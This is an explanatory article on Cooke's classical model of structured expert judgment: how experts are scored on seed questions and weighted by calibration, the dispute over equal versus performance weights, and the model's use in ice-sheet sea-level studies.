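# Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by measured calibration to counter overly narrow intervals

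## How the classical model scores and weights experts

Cooke's classical model is a method for questioning experts about uncertain quantities and combining their answers into a single probability distribution. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed it with colleagues in the late 1980s, and analysts have since applied it to nuclear accidents, volcanoes, public health, invasive species and banking. Unlike an ordinary survey of experts, it includes a test on questions from their own field whose answers the analyst can check. Experts whose stated uncertainty fits the true answers get more weight on the questions nobody can check.

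Some decisions depend on quantities for which there are no data. A regulator may have to set a limit for a new substance, for example, even though nobody will test its toxicity on people. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, note that analysts in this position have few alternatives to asking experts, whether they take one person's best guess or follow a documented procedure for obtaining and combining judgments as probabilities. Practitioners call the documented procedure structured expert elicitation. They want ranges as well as best guesses, partly because best guesses can be far off. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' single-number forecasts vary widely and that their errors have very fat tails, meaning that a few are enormous.

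About nine in ten of an expert's 90% intervals should contain the true value. The share that does is the expert's coverage, and in practice it tends to be lower than that. Intervals that miss too often are a sign of overprecision, which is excessive certainty about one's own estimates. Overprecision is one reason why only 140 of the 530 experts in the studies collected by Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, would pass a conventional statistical test of their probabilities. Some misses are due to chance. If an expert's 90% intervals are sound, Colson and Cooke put the chance of three or more misses in ten at 0.07, of four or more at 0.01, and of five or more at 0.002.

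Bias is a separate fault from overprecision. A biased expert may give intervals of a sensible width but put them in the wrong place, with medians that are regularly too high or too low. Wider intervals would correct overprecision but would not move the medians. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe a panel on Dutch office rents in which only 4 of 16 true values were above the medians of the panel's plain average. This imbalance lowered the average's calibration score, even though its medians were slightly closer to the true values than those of the performance-weighted alternative.

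### Seed questions

Cooke, Mendel and Thijs first proposed scoring experts against data in 1988, and Cooke set out the full theory in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The word "classical" refers to classical hypothesis testing. The analyst treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and measures how well the data support it. A Bayesian analyst would instead update a prior using the experts' answers, but that requires a joint distribution over the unknown quantities, the test questions and everything the experts might say about either.

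A study uses target questions and seed questions. Target questions are the ones the study is meant to answer, and no data are available for them. Seed questions come from the experts' field and have true answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn, but that the experts do not know when they respond. In an example from Hanea and Nane (2021), *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, an analyst in November 2019 asks for the percentage of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2015–2018, knowing that the World Health Organization will publish the figures in December. This is the seed question, and the target question is the percentage in 2030. Forecasts like this one, from the same domain as the target, are the ideal seeds. Unpublished past figures from that domain and forthcoming figures from a neighbouring one are also acceptable, while past figures from a neighbouring domain are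 a last resort.

General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, do not work as seed questions. Colson and Cooke report that experts answer them no better than laypeople, and that skill at them does not predict skill in the expert's own field. Seed questions should also have the same format as the target questions. Cooke's book recommended eight to ten seed questions, while Hanea and Nane argue for at least fifteen when the elicitation lasts a day or more and has no more than 35 target questions.

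The method then depends on whether performance on the seeds is relevant to the targets. Cooke and Goossens frame this as a choice for whoever commissioned the study about whether to give an expert who was confidently far off on the checkable questions as much influence as one who was accurate and informative. They also restrict the method to quantities that nobody can measure in practice but that are related to measurable ones, as human toxicity is to toxicity in animals. This excludes the speed of light, which physicists have measured, and "the proclivities of a god", on which nobody can be an expert. If an analyst cannot find relevant seeds, Cooke and Goossens advise a more modest goal, such as surveying the range of expert opinion.

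### The calibration score

For each question, the expert states three quantiles, usually the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The 5% quantile is the value that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, and the other two are defined the same way. The three values divide the range of possible answers into four bins, and the expert implicitly assigns these bins the probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

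Once the true answers to the N seed questions are in, the analyst counts how many fell into each bin and divides by N. This gives four observed shares, s₁ to s₄, and the analyst compares them with p by computing

T = 2N · Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where an empty bin contributes zero. T is zero when the observed shares equal p exactly, and it grows as they drift apart. If the expert's probabilities are right, and the seeds are independent of one another, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such a variable would come out at least as large as the observed T. In other words it is a p-value. A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means a mismatch that luck can hardly explain. Analysts use it as a grade and do not reject anyone for falling below 0.05.

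The calibration score is coarse with only ten seeds. Each bin must hold a whole number of true answers, so the best attainable counts are (1, 4, 4, 1), which score 0.83. Hanea and Nane also construct two experts whose answers differ only in four medians. One expert's four medians are exactly right, but because a true value equal to the median counts as lying below it, that expert's score drops from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane conclude that differences between respectable scores mean little, especially because the chi-square approximation is poor at this sample size. A score far below 0.05 is still informative.

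The calibration score also measures more than coverage. Suppose an expert's counts are (1, 8, 1, 0). Nine of ten true values lie inside the 90% intervals, which is perfect coverage, yet the calibration score is only about 0.06 because nine of the ten lie below the median. One therefore has to look at the bin counts to tell whether an expert with a low score was overprecise or biased.

### The information score

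An expert could buy good coverage with intervals so wide as to be useless, and so the model includes a second score. For each question the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if known, and extends it by 10% at each end. A flat distribution over this range serves as the background. The analyst then spreads the expert's probability evenly within each bin and computes

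I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the fraction of the range that bin k takes up. The average over all questions is the information score. It is zero for an expert whose distribution is as flat as the background, and it rises as the distribution becomes more concentrated.

Hanea and Nane calculate information scores for some example quantiles on a scale of 0 to 100. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and tightening them to 40, 50 and 60 raises the score to 1.14. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, even though their interval is three times as wide as the one from 40 to 60, because almost half the probability lies between 15 and 17. The score measures how far a distribution is from flat, which depends only partly on the interval's width. The score also depends on the other panellists' answers, which help to set the range, so information scores from different studies are not comparable.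 Analysts use a logarithmic scale when answers span more than about four orders of magnitude.

### From scores to weights

An expert's combined score is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and their performance weight is proportional to it. An example with three invented experts, who each answer ten seed questions, shows how the two scores combine.

| Expert | True answers per bin | Calibration | Information | Combined | Weight before any cut-off |
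|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 5, 5, 0) | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| B | (2, 3, 3, 2) | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| C | (3, 2, 2, 3) | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

On a scale of 0 to 100, with symmetric intervals in the middle, these information scores correspond to 90% intervals about 24 points wide for A, 8 for B and 4 for C. A is if anything slightly too cautious, with no misses when one in ten was expected. B missed four times and C six. C's narrow intervals do little to offset the poor calibration. C would need an information score of about 300 to match A, and the highest that Hanea and Nane found among 322 experts in the older Delft studies was 3.81. Calibration also dominates the product in real panels. Colson and Cooke report that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

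The number of seeds matters as much as the pattern of hits and misses, because a 40% miss rate is much harder to blame on luck after twenty questions than after ten. If both experts kept the same proportions over 20 seeds, giving B counts of (4, 6, 6, 4), B's calibration score would fall from 0.10 to about 0.006 and A's would fall to about 0.24. B's share of the weight would shrink from over a quarter to about 5%.

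Experts whose calibration score lies below a cut-off α get zero weight. Each expert's calibration score is a candidate for α. For each candidate, the analyst forms the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions, which the literature calls the "decision maker". The analyst then reads off its 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on the seed questions and scores it as if it were one more expert. The analyst chooses the α whose decision maker has the highest combined score. With A, B and C, the three options are to keep everyone, drop C, or keep A alone. The bin counts are not enough to determine which is best, because the pooled quantiles depend on where the three experts' distributions lie.

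Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, recalls that his theory required a positive cut-off α but did not fix its level, and that Simon French, a specialist in decision analysis, later suggested setting it by optimisation. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these panels, prefers a cut-off low enough that every expert keeps some weight. Cooke thinks this is not really consistent with the theory but grants that it has worked well.

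The analyst does not simply search for the weights that give the best pooled score, because when Cooke and Goossens tried this on real data, the resulting weights bore little relation to how well the individual experts had done. In the office-rent panel, combining the first and third portfolio managers would have scored higher than using the first alone, but it would have given zero weight to the second manager, whose calibration (0.15) was better than the third's (0.02). The cut-off rule forbids skipping a better-calibrated expert in this way.

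Experts with zero weight still help to set the ranges. Hanea and Nane cite a panel on ice sheets in which removing one such expert cut the pooled distribution's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

The weights so far have been global weights, which give each expert one weight for the whole study and use the expert's average information over all the seeds. Item-specific weights instead use the information score on the question at hand, so experts who feel unsure about a question can reduce their weight on it by widening their interval. If B's information on some target question were 0.5 instead of 2.0, B's weight there would drop from 0.27 to about 0.08. This helps only if experts know which questions they know less about. Cooke and Goossens use global weights unless item-specific weights do markedly better.

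### Pooling distributions or averaging quantiles

The model averages the experts' probabilities. For any value x, the pooled probability that an unknown quantity falls below x is the weighted average of the probabilities the experts give for that event. A simpler method averages the experts' 5% quantiles, medians and 95% quantiles separately. The two methods can give very different results when experts disagree.

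Suppose one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives an interval from 5 to 6, a region that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the distributions preserves their disagreement as uncertainty, giving an interval from about 0 to about 11, with some nine-tenths of the probability inside the two original intervals. *More on averaging quantiles*, from TU Delft OpenCourseWare, gives an invented example with unequal weights. One expert puts the chance of a dike failure at 2% to 10%, with a median of 5%; the other's median is 85% and upper quantile 90%. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the pooled distribution has a median of 6% and runs from 2% to 86%, so the second expert barely changes the median but greatly extends the upper tail.

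Cooke's 2022 paper gives the general reason. For two experts with equal weights, means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the variance of the pooled distribution is

(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4

and the second term grows with the distance between the experts. Quantile averaging has no such term. Its interval is as wide as the experts' intervals are on average, however far apart they lie.

Quantile averaging still has serious defenders. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that it has the same mean as distribution averaging and is always sharper. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, note that pooled distributions can be too wide. The extra width would be a drawback if every expert were well calibrated, but it helps correct for experts whose intervals are too narrow. Cooke's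 tests on 49 studies rejected the quantile average at the 5% level in 28 of them, compared with 2 for equally weighted distributions and 3 for performance-weighted ones. He does recommend quantile averaging for interpolation, such as estimating one expert's uncertainty about a pollution plume at 15 km from their uncertainty at 10 km and 20 km, where the two distributions describe different quantities and do not conflict.

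### Does the score reward honesty?

Experts who know the formula might report something other than what they believe to gain weight. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report lowers that expected score. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether Cooke's weights give experts a positive incentive to report honestly on each variable. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, lists Clemen among the critics who have pointed out that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule.

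An expert with 20 seed questions could get a perfect calibration score of 1 without believing any of her answers. She could place one interval far above any plausible answer and another far below, then give enormous intervals on the other eighteen, with a median that is far too high on nine and far too low on nine. Her counts would be (1, 9, 9, 1), exactly the proportions in p. She might not get a low information score either, because a median close to one end of a huge interval counts as informative, as the quantiles 15, 17 and 75 did. However, she would have to explain her answers to an analyst who records the reasoning behind each one.

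In reply, Cooke (2016) proves in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that the combined score with its cut-off is strictly proper in the long run for average probabilities. Suppose an expert believes that the true answers will fall into the four bins in certain average proportions, but states different ones. As the number of seeds N grows, she must expect the observed shares to settle on the proportions she believes in. T, computed from the proportions she stated, then grows in proportion to N until it passes any threshold, and her expected score falls to zero. If she had stated the proportions she believed in, her expected score would have approached a positive number. The information factor cannot reverse this as long as it stays within fixed positive bounds.

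The theorem is sound, but it leaves Clemen's question largely open. Ten seeds fall far short of the long run, and the theorem's guarantee covers averages over a set of questions, which is weaker than a guarantee about each question. The trickster who gives twenty absurd answers has average probabilities that match p perfectly, so the theorem does not show that she would be penalized.

Cooke also argues that rules which do reward honesty on each question measure the wrong thing. In his *Response to discussants*, two forecasters each give 1,000 daily probabilities of rain, 100 days at each of ten levels from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rains on exactly the stated share of days at every level, such as 5 of the 100 days marked 5%. For the second, it never rains on days marked 45% or lower and always rains on days marked 55% or higher. The quadratic score, a standard strictly proper rule, ranks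 the second forecaster above the first, 0.835 to 0.665, even though the second's probabilities are far from the observed frequencies.

Whether that is a defect depends on what the forecasts are for. The second forecaster separates wet days from dry ones without error, so anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should prefer her. The first is better for someone who must put the stated probabilities directly into a risk calculation, which is the kind of user the classical model serves. Neither argument establishes that performance weights produce better pooled distributions than equal weights do. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that no theorem guarantees it and that artificial counterexamples are easy to build, so the question is empirical.

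## What the records of past expert panels show

By 2006, analysts had run 45 panels with seed questions, all under contract to clients who reviewed and accepted the results. Cooke and Goossens compiled the records into the TU Delft database, which holds 67,001 probability distributions from 521 experts. About three quarters of these distributions concern volcanoes, dams and nuclear safety, but other panels covered option trading, SARS and falls from ladders.

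The early panels vary in design, with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions. Later ones are better funded and more uniform. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies from after 2006, with a total of 530 experts and 580 seed questions. No expert served on more than one of these panels. Neither collection is a random sample of experts, since clients chose the topics and TU Delft took part in most of the early panels. The data are public, so critics have been able to run their own tests.

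### How often the intervals miss

About three quarters of the 530 experts had a calibration score below 0.05. If their probabilities were sound and the seed questions independent, only about one in twenty would have scored that low. Bias can also produce a low score, so coverage figures are needed to show how much of the problem is overprecision.

One panel advised the Australian Department of Defence on how many aircraft of a new type it should expect to lose. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability. Application and evidence for structured elicitation protocols*, report that the median expert's initial 90% intervals contained 5 of 14 true values, or 36%. This figure covers nine experts and excludes another eleven who had looked up or already knew the source of at least one answer. It may be somewhat too low, because some first-round questions asked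 for ratios in a way that possibly confused the experts. When the experts revised their answers after a group discussion, eight of the nine improved their coverage, by a median of 18 percentage points. Six of the nine still had calibration scores below 0.05.

Coverage varies too much for one panel to represent the others. In *A study of expert overconfidence*, Lin and Bier (2008) examined roughly 5,000 intervals at the 90% level from the Delft data and found that overprecision differed significantly between studies, between experts and between questions.

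McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% intervals typically contain the truth about half the time. They asked IT professionals and University of California, San Diego students about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. Experts' intervals were closer to the true values but also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out, so experts were about as overprecise as novices.

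### Seeds that share a cause

The calibration score treats the seeds as independent, but often they are not. In a panel on political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in 2016 in eight regions of the world. An unforeseen worldwide surge would have pushed many of the eight answers above the experts' medians. The score would then have treated an expert's single mistake as up to eight independent ones.

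Calleo corrects for dependence between seed questions by dividing T, the statistic behind the calibration score, by a "design effect". With a design effect of 2, twenty seeds count as ten. Across 45 published studies with 453 experts, 75.1% of the experts have calibration scores below 0.05 without a correction, 61.1% with an assumed design effect of 1.5, and 52.5% with an assumed 2. For three studies whose seeds had recorded regions and periods, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, which puts the design effect between about 1.4 and 1.9.

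Dependence therefore explains some of the low scores, but probably not most of them. In Calleo's simulations with 20 seeds and a design effect of around 2, the uncorrected score put 18% to 25% of perfectly calibrated experts below 0.05, far short of 75%. The correction also weakens the test, so some experts may score above 0.05 only because their miscalibration has become harder to detect. For example, the test detected 65% of simulated experts whose intervals were about two thirds of the right width when it used 30 independent seeds, but 34% when the seeds were strongly dependent and the correction was based on the true dependence.

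If most of the answers turn out higher than the experts' medians, the experts may have shared a bias, or one unexpected event may have affected all the seed variables. Statistical analysis of a single panel can't separate these explanations. Calleo notes that doing so takes outside information, such as past data on the same quantities.

Calleo's 75.1% does not independently confirm the three quarters found by Cooke and colleagues, because many of Calleo's 45 studies are probably among the 49 recent ones. Calleo describes the data as the 2008 database, but the studies cannot be the 45 early panels. None of them has more than 21 seeds, while several early panels had more than 30. Sixteen asked for five quantiles, but only five of the early panels did, and the questions about 2016 came later.

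### Whether differences between experts last

Weighting experts by their performance makes sense only if good performers stay good. Cooke and colleagues tested the opposite idea, the random expert hypothesis. It holds that panel members' scores differ only because of temporary influences such as fatigue, distraction or the choice of questions. If so, swapping answers among members should make no difference.

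Researchers reanalyzed 49 studies by randomly reassigning the panel's answers to each seed question, so that every "scrambled expert" had one real answer to each question, usually from many different people. They scored the scrambled panel in the normal way and repeated the process 1,000 times for each study. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels' averages, compared with about 2.5 studies expected by chance. Scrambling tends to lower the average because it mixes the answers of well-calibrated experts with those of poorly calibrated ones, and few of the mixtures score well.

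The evidence for persistent differences between experts was strongest for the poorest performers, because scrambling reproduced very high scores more easily than very low ones. Cooke and colleagues also estimate that the random expert hypothesis might be true in about a fifth of the studies, in which case there would be no persistent differences for the weights to reflect.

The scrambling test checks whether experts' performance persists across the questions of one elicitation. It doesn't show whether experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the target questions, or would do well again a year later. Related seed questions may also inflate the result. An expert who underestimates terrorist attacks in one region will probably underestimate them in others, and scrambling breaks up this pattern even if a single mistaken belief caused it.

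Cooke and colleagues go further and argue that rejecting the random expert hypothesis means rejecting the view that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. This does not follow, because experts may differ in lasting ways while the seeds are too few to show who is better, and equal weights could then do just as well. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that calibration varied less between experts than it did from random variation in the questions and true values, and concluded that screening experts with seeds may achieve little. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that it takes 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration.

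### What weighting adds

Performance weights almost always score better than equal weights on the seed questions used to set them. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, reports that they did so in 76 of 78 studies. Much of this advantage arises because the analyst tunes the calibration cut-off to those same questions.

Cross-validation is a fairer test. The analyst sets the weights with some of the seeds and scores the pooled distribution on the others. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose eight for weighting and two for scoring, and the analyst averages the results over all 45. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). The combined score of performance weights was typically 3.36 times that of equal weights when the same seeds were used for weighting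 and scoring, but only 1.44 times on held-out seeds. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to all 49 studies, performance weights outscored equal weights in 42, and the average ratio was 1.63.

The gain from performance weights comes from their higher information score, which was about twice that of equal weights in the 33 studies. This corresponds roughly to 90% intervals half as wide. Across the 49 studies, performance weights had a lower average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54).

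Cooke and colleagues consider this loss modest, but a two-question test can barely detect overprecision. If true values are equally likely to fall above and below the median, a pooled distribution with the correct 90% coverage would average about 0.56 on two-question tests, and one with only 75% coverage would average about 0.44. This calculation can't establish the actual coverage, because the real test sets vary in size and bias also lowers the scores. But a drop from 0.54 to 0.43 could hide a good deal of overprecision, while the gain in information counts in full. When Colson and Cooke held back half of the seeds, performance weights kept a smaller lead, winning 22 of 33 studies with an average ratio of 1.28. Those weights were also based on fewer seeds, which should make them perform worse.

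Performance weights also do better on most other measures of accuracy. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, applied five measures to 6,864 estimates from 49 studies, and performance weights were more accurate than equal weights on four of them. The advantage is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Cooke's own score, although this result fits poorly with the cross-validation, in which equal weights were better calibrated.

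Weighting helps most when at least one expert on the panel scores well on calibration. In the 49 studies, the average ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was below.

### The dispute over equal weights

Early cross-validations were less favourable. Clemen (2008) left out one seed at a time, recomputed the weights and scored the pooled distribution on the missing seed. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng applied the same procedure to 28 of the early panels in 2008 and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but found no significant difference when they extended it to 40 panels in 2009. Flandoli and colleagues (2011) held back larger sets of seeds in five datasets and generally found performance weights better calibrated, but Williams and colleagues cite that study as evidence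 that equal weights do about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse.

Colson and Cooke object that leaving out one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two experts deserve equal weight, and the pooled chance of either side is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled chance of tails used to predict that toss falls to 32%. Leaving out a head lowers the pooled chance of heads by the same amount. The bias is real, although two opposite experts with a perfectly balanced record are an extreme case. Colson and Cooke also report large differences between Lin and Cheng's scores and the published ones.

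Related seeds bias cross-validation in the other direction. If a random split uses seeds about attacks in one region to set the weights and seeds about attacks in another to test them, an expert who happened to foresee the surge in attacks scores well on both sets. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds on the same side of the split. The margin of 1.63 remains uncertain until someone repeats the test on the 49 studies with related seeds kept together.

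Calleo's simulations suggest that optimising the cut-off loses much of the potential benefit of weighting. Each simulated panel had eight experts and 20 seeds, and Calleo compared the pooled distributions on 40 new questions using a proper scoring rule that penalises errors in the quantiles. With the usual optimised cut-off, performance weights scored between 1% worse and 6% better than equal weights. With no cut-off, so that no expert was excluded, they scored 16% to 19% better. Optimisation put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, which lost most of the benefit of pooling. The simulated experts were designed to differ in skill, so real panels may gain less, but the result supports Aspinall's preference for a low cut-off.

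Pooling may matter more than the choice of weights. In the Australian defence panel, the equally weighted pool's intervals contained 13 of the 14 true values, more than any individual's did, but they were about twice as wide as a typical expert's. Performance weights gave the same coverage with somewhat narrower intervals. Hemming and colleagues measured this on the same seed questions they used to set the weights, so the result probably overstates the benefit of performance weighting.

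Williams and colleagues compared equal and performance-based weights with a third approach, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which experts discuss their individual distributions and agree on one that an impartial observer might hold. The framework did best in their elicitation for a clinical trial on motor neurone disease, but that was a single exercise.

### Point forecasts

The simplest way to get a single best estimate is to average the experts' medians, but Cooke and colleagues found that it is better to pool the full distributions and take the median of the result. Averaging the medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as pooling with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as pooling with performance weights. Pooling therefore reduced errors by about 32% with equal weights and about 39% with performance weights, not the 65% that Cooke and colleagues report for the latter. Most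 of the improvement comes from pooling the distributions. Performance weights reduce the remaining error by only about another 12%, and this comparison again tests the weights on the same seed questions used to set them.

In a panel for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The actual number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot but, as in the dike example, they hardly move the median of a pooled distribution.

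Recruiting more experts does not solve this problem if their errors have fat tails. Errors in a large group normally tend to cancel out, but with fat tails, a larger group is also more likely to include a forecast extreme enough to shift the whole average. Using simulated data, Cooke showed in 2026 that such averages may never converge, and his data from real panels have the same kind of tails. He found that adding experts, or making a panel more diverse, made averaged point forecasts worse but helped when the experts gave probability distributions. He advises against combining point forecasts by any method. The argument about averages does not by itself rule out taking the median, which one extreme forecast can barely move, but that median would still give the user no measure of uncertainty.

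## Applications to ice sheets and pandemics

Clients commission expert panels to answer the target questions, but cross-validation on seed questions does not test those answers. The analyst must also make decisions that the scoring formulas do not cover, such as whom to invite, what to ask, and how to turn the answers into the number the client wants. These decisions mattered a great deal in two panels on the polar ice sheets and one on contacts between people in English primary schools.

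### The 2013 ice-sheet study

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are the largest source of uncertainty in sea level projections, because models still represent the flow and break-up of ice poorly. In 2013 the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published a study that applied the classical model to the answers of 13 experts. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) report the 2013 study's main result. For 3.5 °C of warming, it was a median contribution of 29 cm between 2010 and 2100, with a 90% interval from 10 to 84 cm.

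The Dutch climate scientists de Vries and van de Wal criticised the study in 2015. Their main objection, which they restated in *Response to commentary* (2016), was that nobody had asked the experts to estimate the ice sheets' cumulative contribution to sea level. The experts had estimated how fast Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would each be adding to sea level in 2100. To turn these rates into a total, Bamber and Aspinall had to fit a curve to each set of quantiles and assume how the ice sheets' contributions were correlated and how the rates would change over the century. De Vries and van de Wal found that such choices strongly affected the result. They also objected that only 5 of the 13 experts had more than a negligible weight, although the panel disagreed widely about the worst cases.

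Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) mostly defend the weighting in their reply, *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. They point out that the critics' alternative, a "consensus distribution", amounts to averaging the experts' quantiles, a method that often fails calibration tests. Averaging quantiles takes the harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities at matching quantiles, which stays close to the smallest number. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.02, so one sceptical expert can almost rule out a value that another finds likely.

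The reply is convincing about quantile averaging, but it doesn't address the main objection. Good calibration on the seed questions is little help if the analysts' own assumptions determine the upper end of the result. De Vries and van de Wal add that they could not reproduce the pooled figures from the published answers, even with equal weights.

### The 2018 workshops

Bamber and Aspinall, now with Cooke and two climate scientists, ran a larger elicitation in 2018. Thirteen experts met in Washington in January and nine near London in February. Nine others declined, five because they did not want to take part. Each workshop lasted two days. The experts discussed the questions as a group, then answered privately, which took six to eight hours. On the second day they saw provisional results and could revise their answers, but few did.

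The experts gave quantiles for three processes on each ice sheet: accumulation of snow, runoff of meltwater, and discharge of ice into the sea. They did this for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300 on two warming paths, one levelling off in 2100 at 2 °C above preindustrial temperatures and the other at 5 °C. Runoff plus discharge minus accumulation gives the ice sheet's contribution to sea level. This time the targets were cumulative contributions, which removed one of the steps that de Vries and van de Wal had criticised.

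The experts also estimated how the processes depend on one another, which the 2013 study had left to the analysts. For example, each expert estimated the probability that runoff would exceed their 95% quantile for runoff if discharge from Greenland exceeded their 95% quantile for discharge. This probability would be 5% if the two were unrelated. A higher probability means that high values tend to occur together, which makes a very large total more likely. The usual Gaussian model of correlation cannot represent this, because it treats the most extreme values as nearly independent. Including these estimates of dependence raised the overall estimates by roughly 15%.

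There were sixteen seed questions. The briefing sent to the experts illustrated the format with a seed question from the 2013 study, which asked for the average gain or loss of ice, in kilograms per square metre, on Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009–2010.

The analysis covers 20 of the 22 experts. It excludes one European who had understood the three processes differently from the questionnaire and one American who had misread the baseline values. The pooled results for 2100, in centimetres above the 2000 level, were as follows.

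| Warming in 2100 | Ice sheets: median | Ice sheets: 5–95% | Total rise: median | Total rise: 5–95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 | 3–81 | 69 | 36–126 |
| 5 °C | 51 | 7–178 | 111 | 62–238 |

The panel supplied only the ice-sheet columns. To get the total, Bamber and colleagues added existing projections for the expansion of warming seawater, for mountain glaciers and for water stored on land. They concluded that coastal planners should consider a rise of more than 2 m this century.

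That was well above the range in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) 2013 assessment, which gave a likely ice-sheet contribution of 6 to 35 cm under high emissions. After adjusting for temperature, Bamber and colleagues put the upper end of the comparable range at 94 cm. The IPCC used the 2018 experts' distributions in its 2021 assessment, but only for its low-confidence projections, which it kept separate from its main ranges. It warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 under very high emissions.

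The experts were also less certain than those in the earlier study. Before the analysts added the ice loss already under way, the new 90% intervals ran from −5 to 73 cm at 2 °C and from −1 to 170 cm at 5 °C, compared with 10 to 84 cm at 3.5 °C in 2013. Bamber and colleagues attribute the greater uncertainty to a better grasp of how complicated the problem is, including newly proposed mechanisms such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs. New evidence should, on average, narrow a sound forecaster's interval, though it can sometimes widen it. The wider intervals are therefore weak evidence that the 2013 interval was too narrow, although the questions and temperatures differed.

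### Who carried the weight

Calibration scores on the 16 seed questions ranged from 0.52 to about 0.00000001, and 14 of the 20 experts scored below 0.05, close to the three quarters found across other panels. Bamber and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.01, which left six American and two European experts. Two of the Americans had 58% of the weight between them, and the two Europeans had 12%.

The usual optimised cut-off would have kept only the top two experts. Bamber and colleagues preferred the lower cut-off because it represented both workshops and reduced the combined score only slightly, from 0.491 to 0.480. The optimised pool's published scores match those of the best-calibrated expert, so that pool may have relied on that expert alone rather than on two.

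On the seed questions, the performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.63, compared with 0.13 for equal weights on all 20 experts, and it was also more informative. This comparison uses the same questions that set the weights. The next table shows the effect on the target questions about the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 at 5 °C of warming. Values are in centimetres and exclude the roughly 8 cm expected if ice loss continued at the 2000–2010 rate.

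| Pool | Dependence between processes | Mean | 5% | Median | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 experts, equal weights | ignored | 86 | 12 | 81 | 177 |
| Eight experts, equal weights | included | 63 | −1 | 46 | 179 |
| Eight experts, performance weights | included | 59 | −1 | 43 | 170 |
| Optimised cut-off | ignored | 56 | 1 | 51 | 130 |

The means can be compared across rows that treat dependence differently, because dependence does not affect the mean of a sum, but the quantiles are not strictly comparable. Excluding twelve experts lowered the mean from 86 to 63 cm. Weighting the other eight by performance lowered it by only another 4 cm. The excluded experts therefore expected about 100 cm on average, more than 50% above the average for the eight who stayed. The main paper compares performance weights only with equal weights for the same eight experts, so its comparison leaves out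 most of the effect of the scoring.

An earlier pilot had a similar result. For 3 °C of warming, the mean was 62 cm with equal weights on all nine experts and 34 cm with performance weights, which gave weight to only two of them. Including dependence raised the 95% quantile by less than 7 cm.

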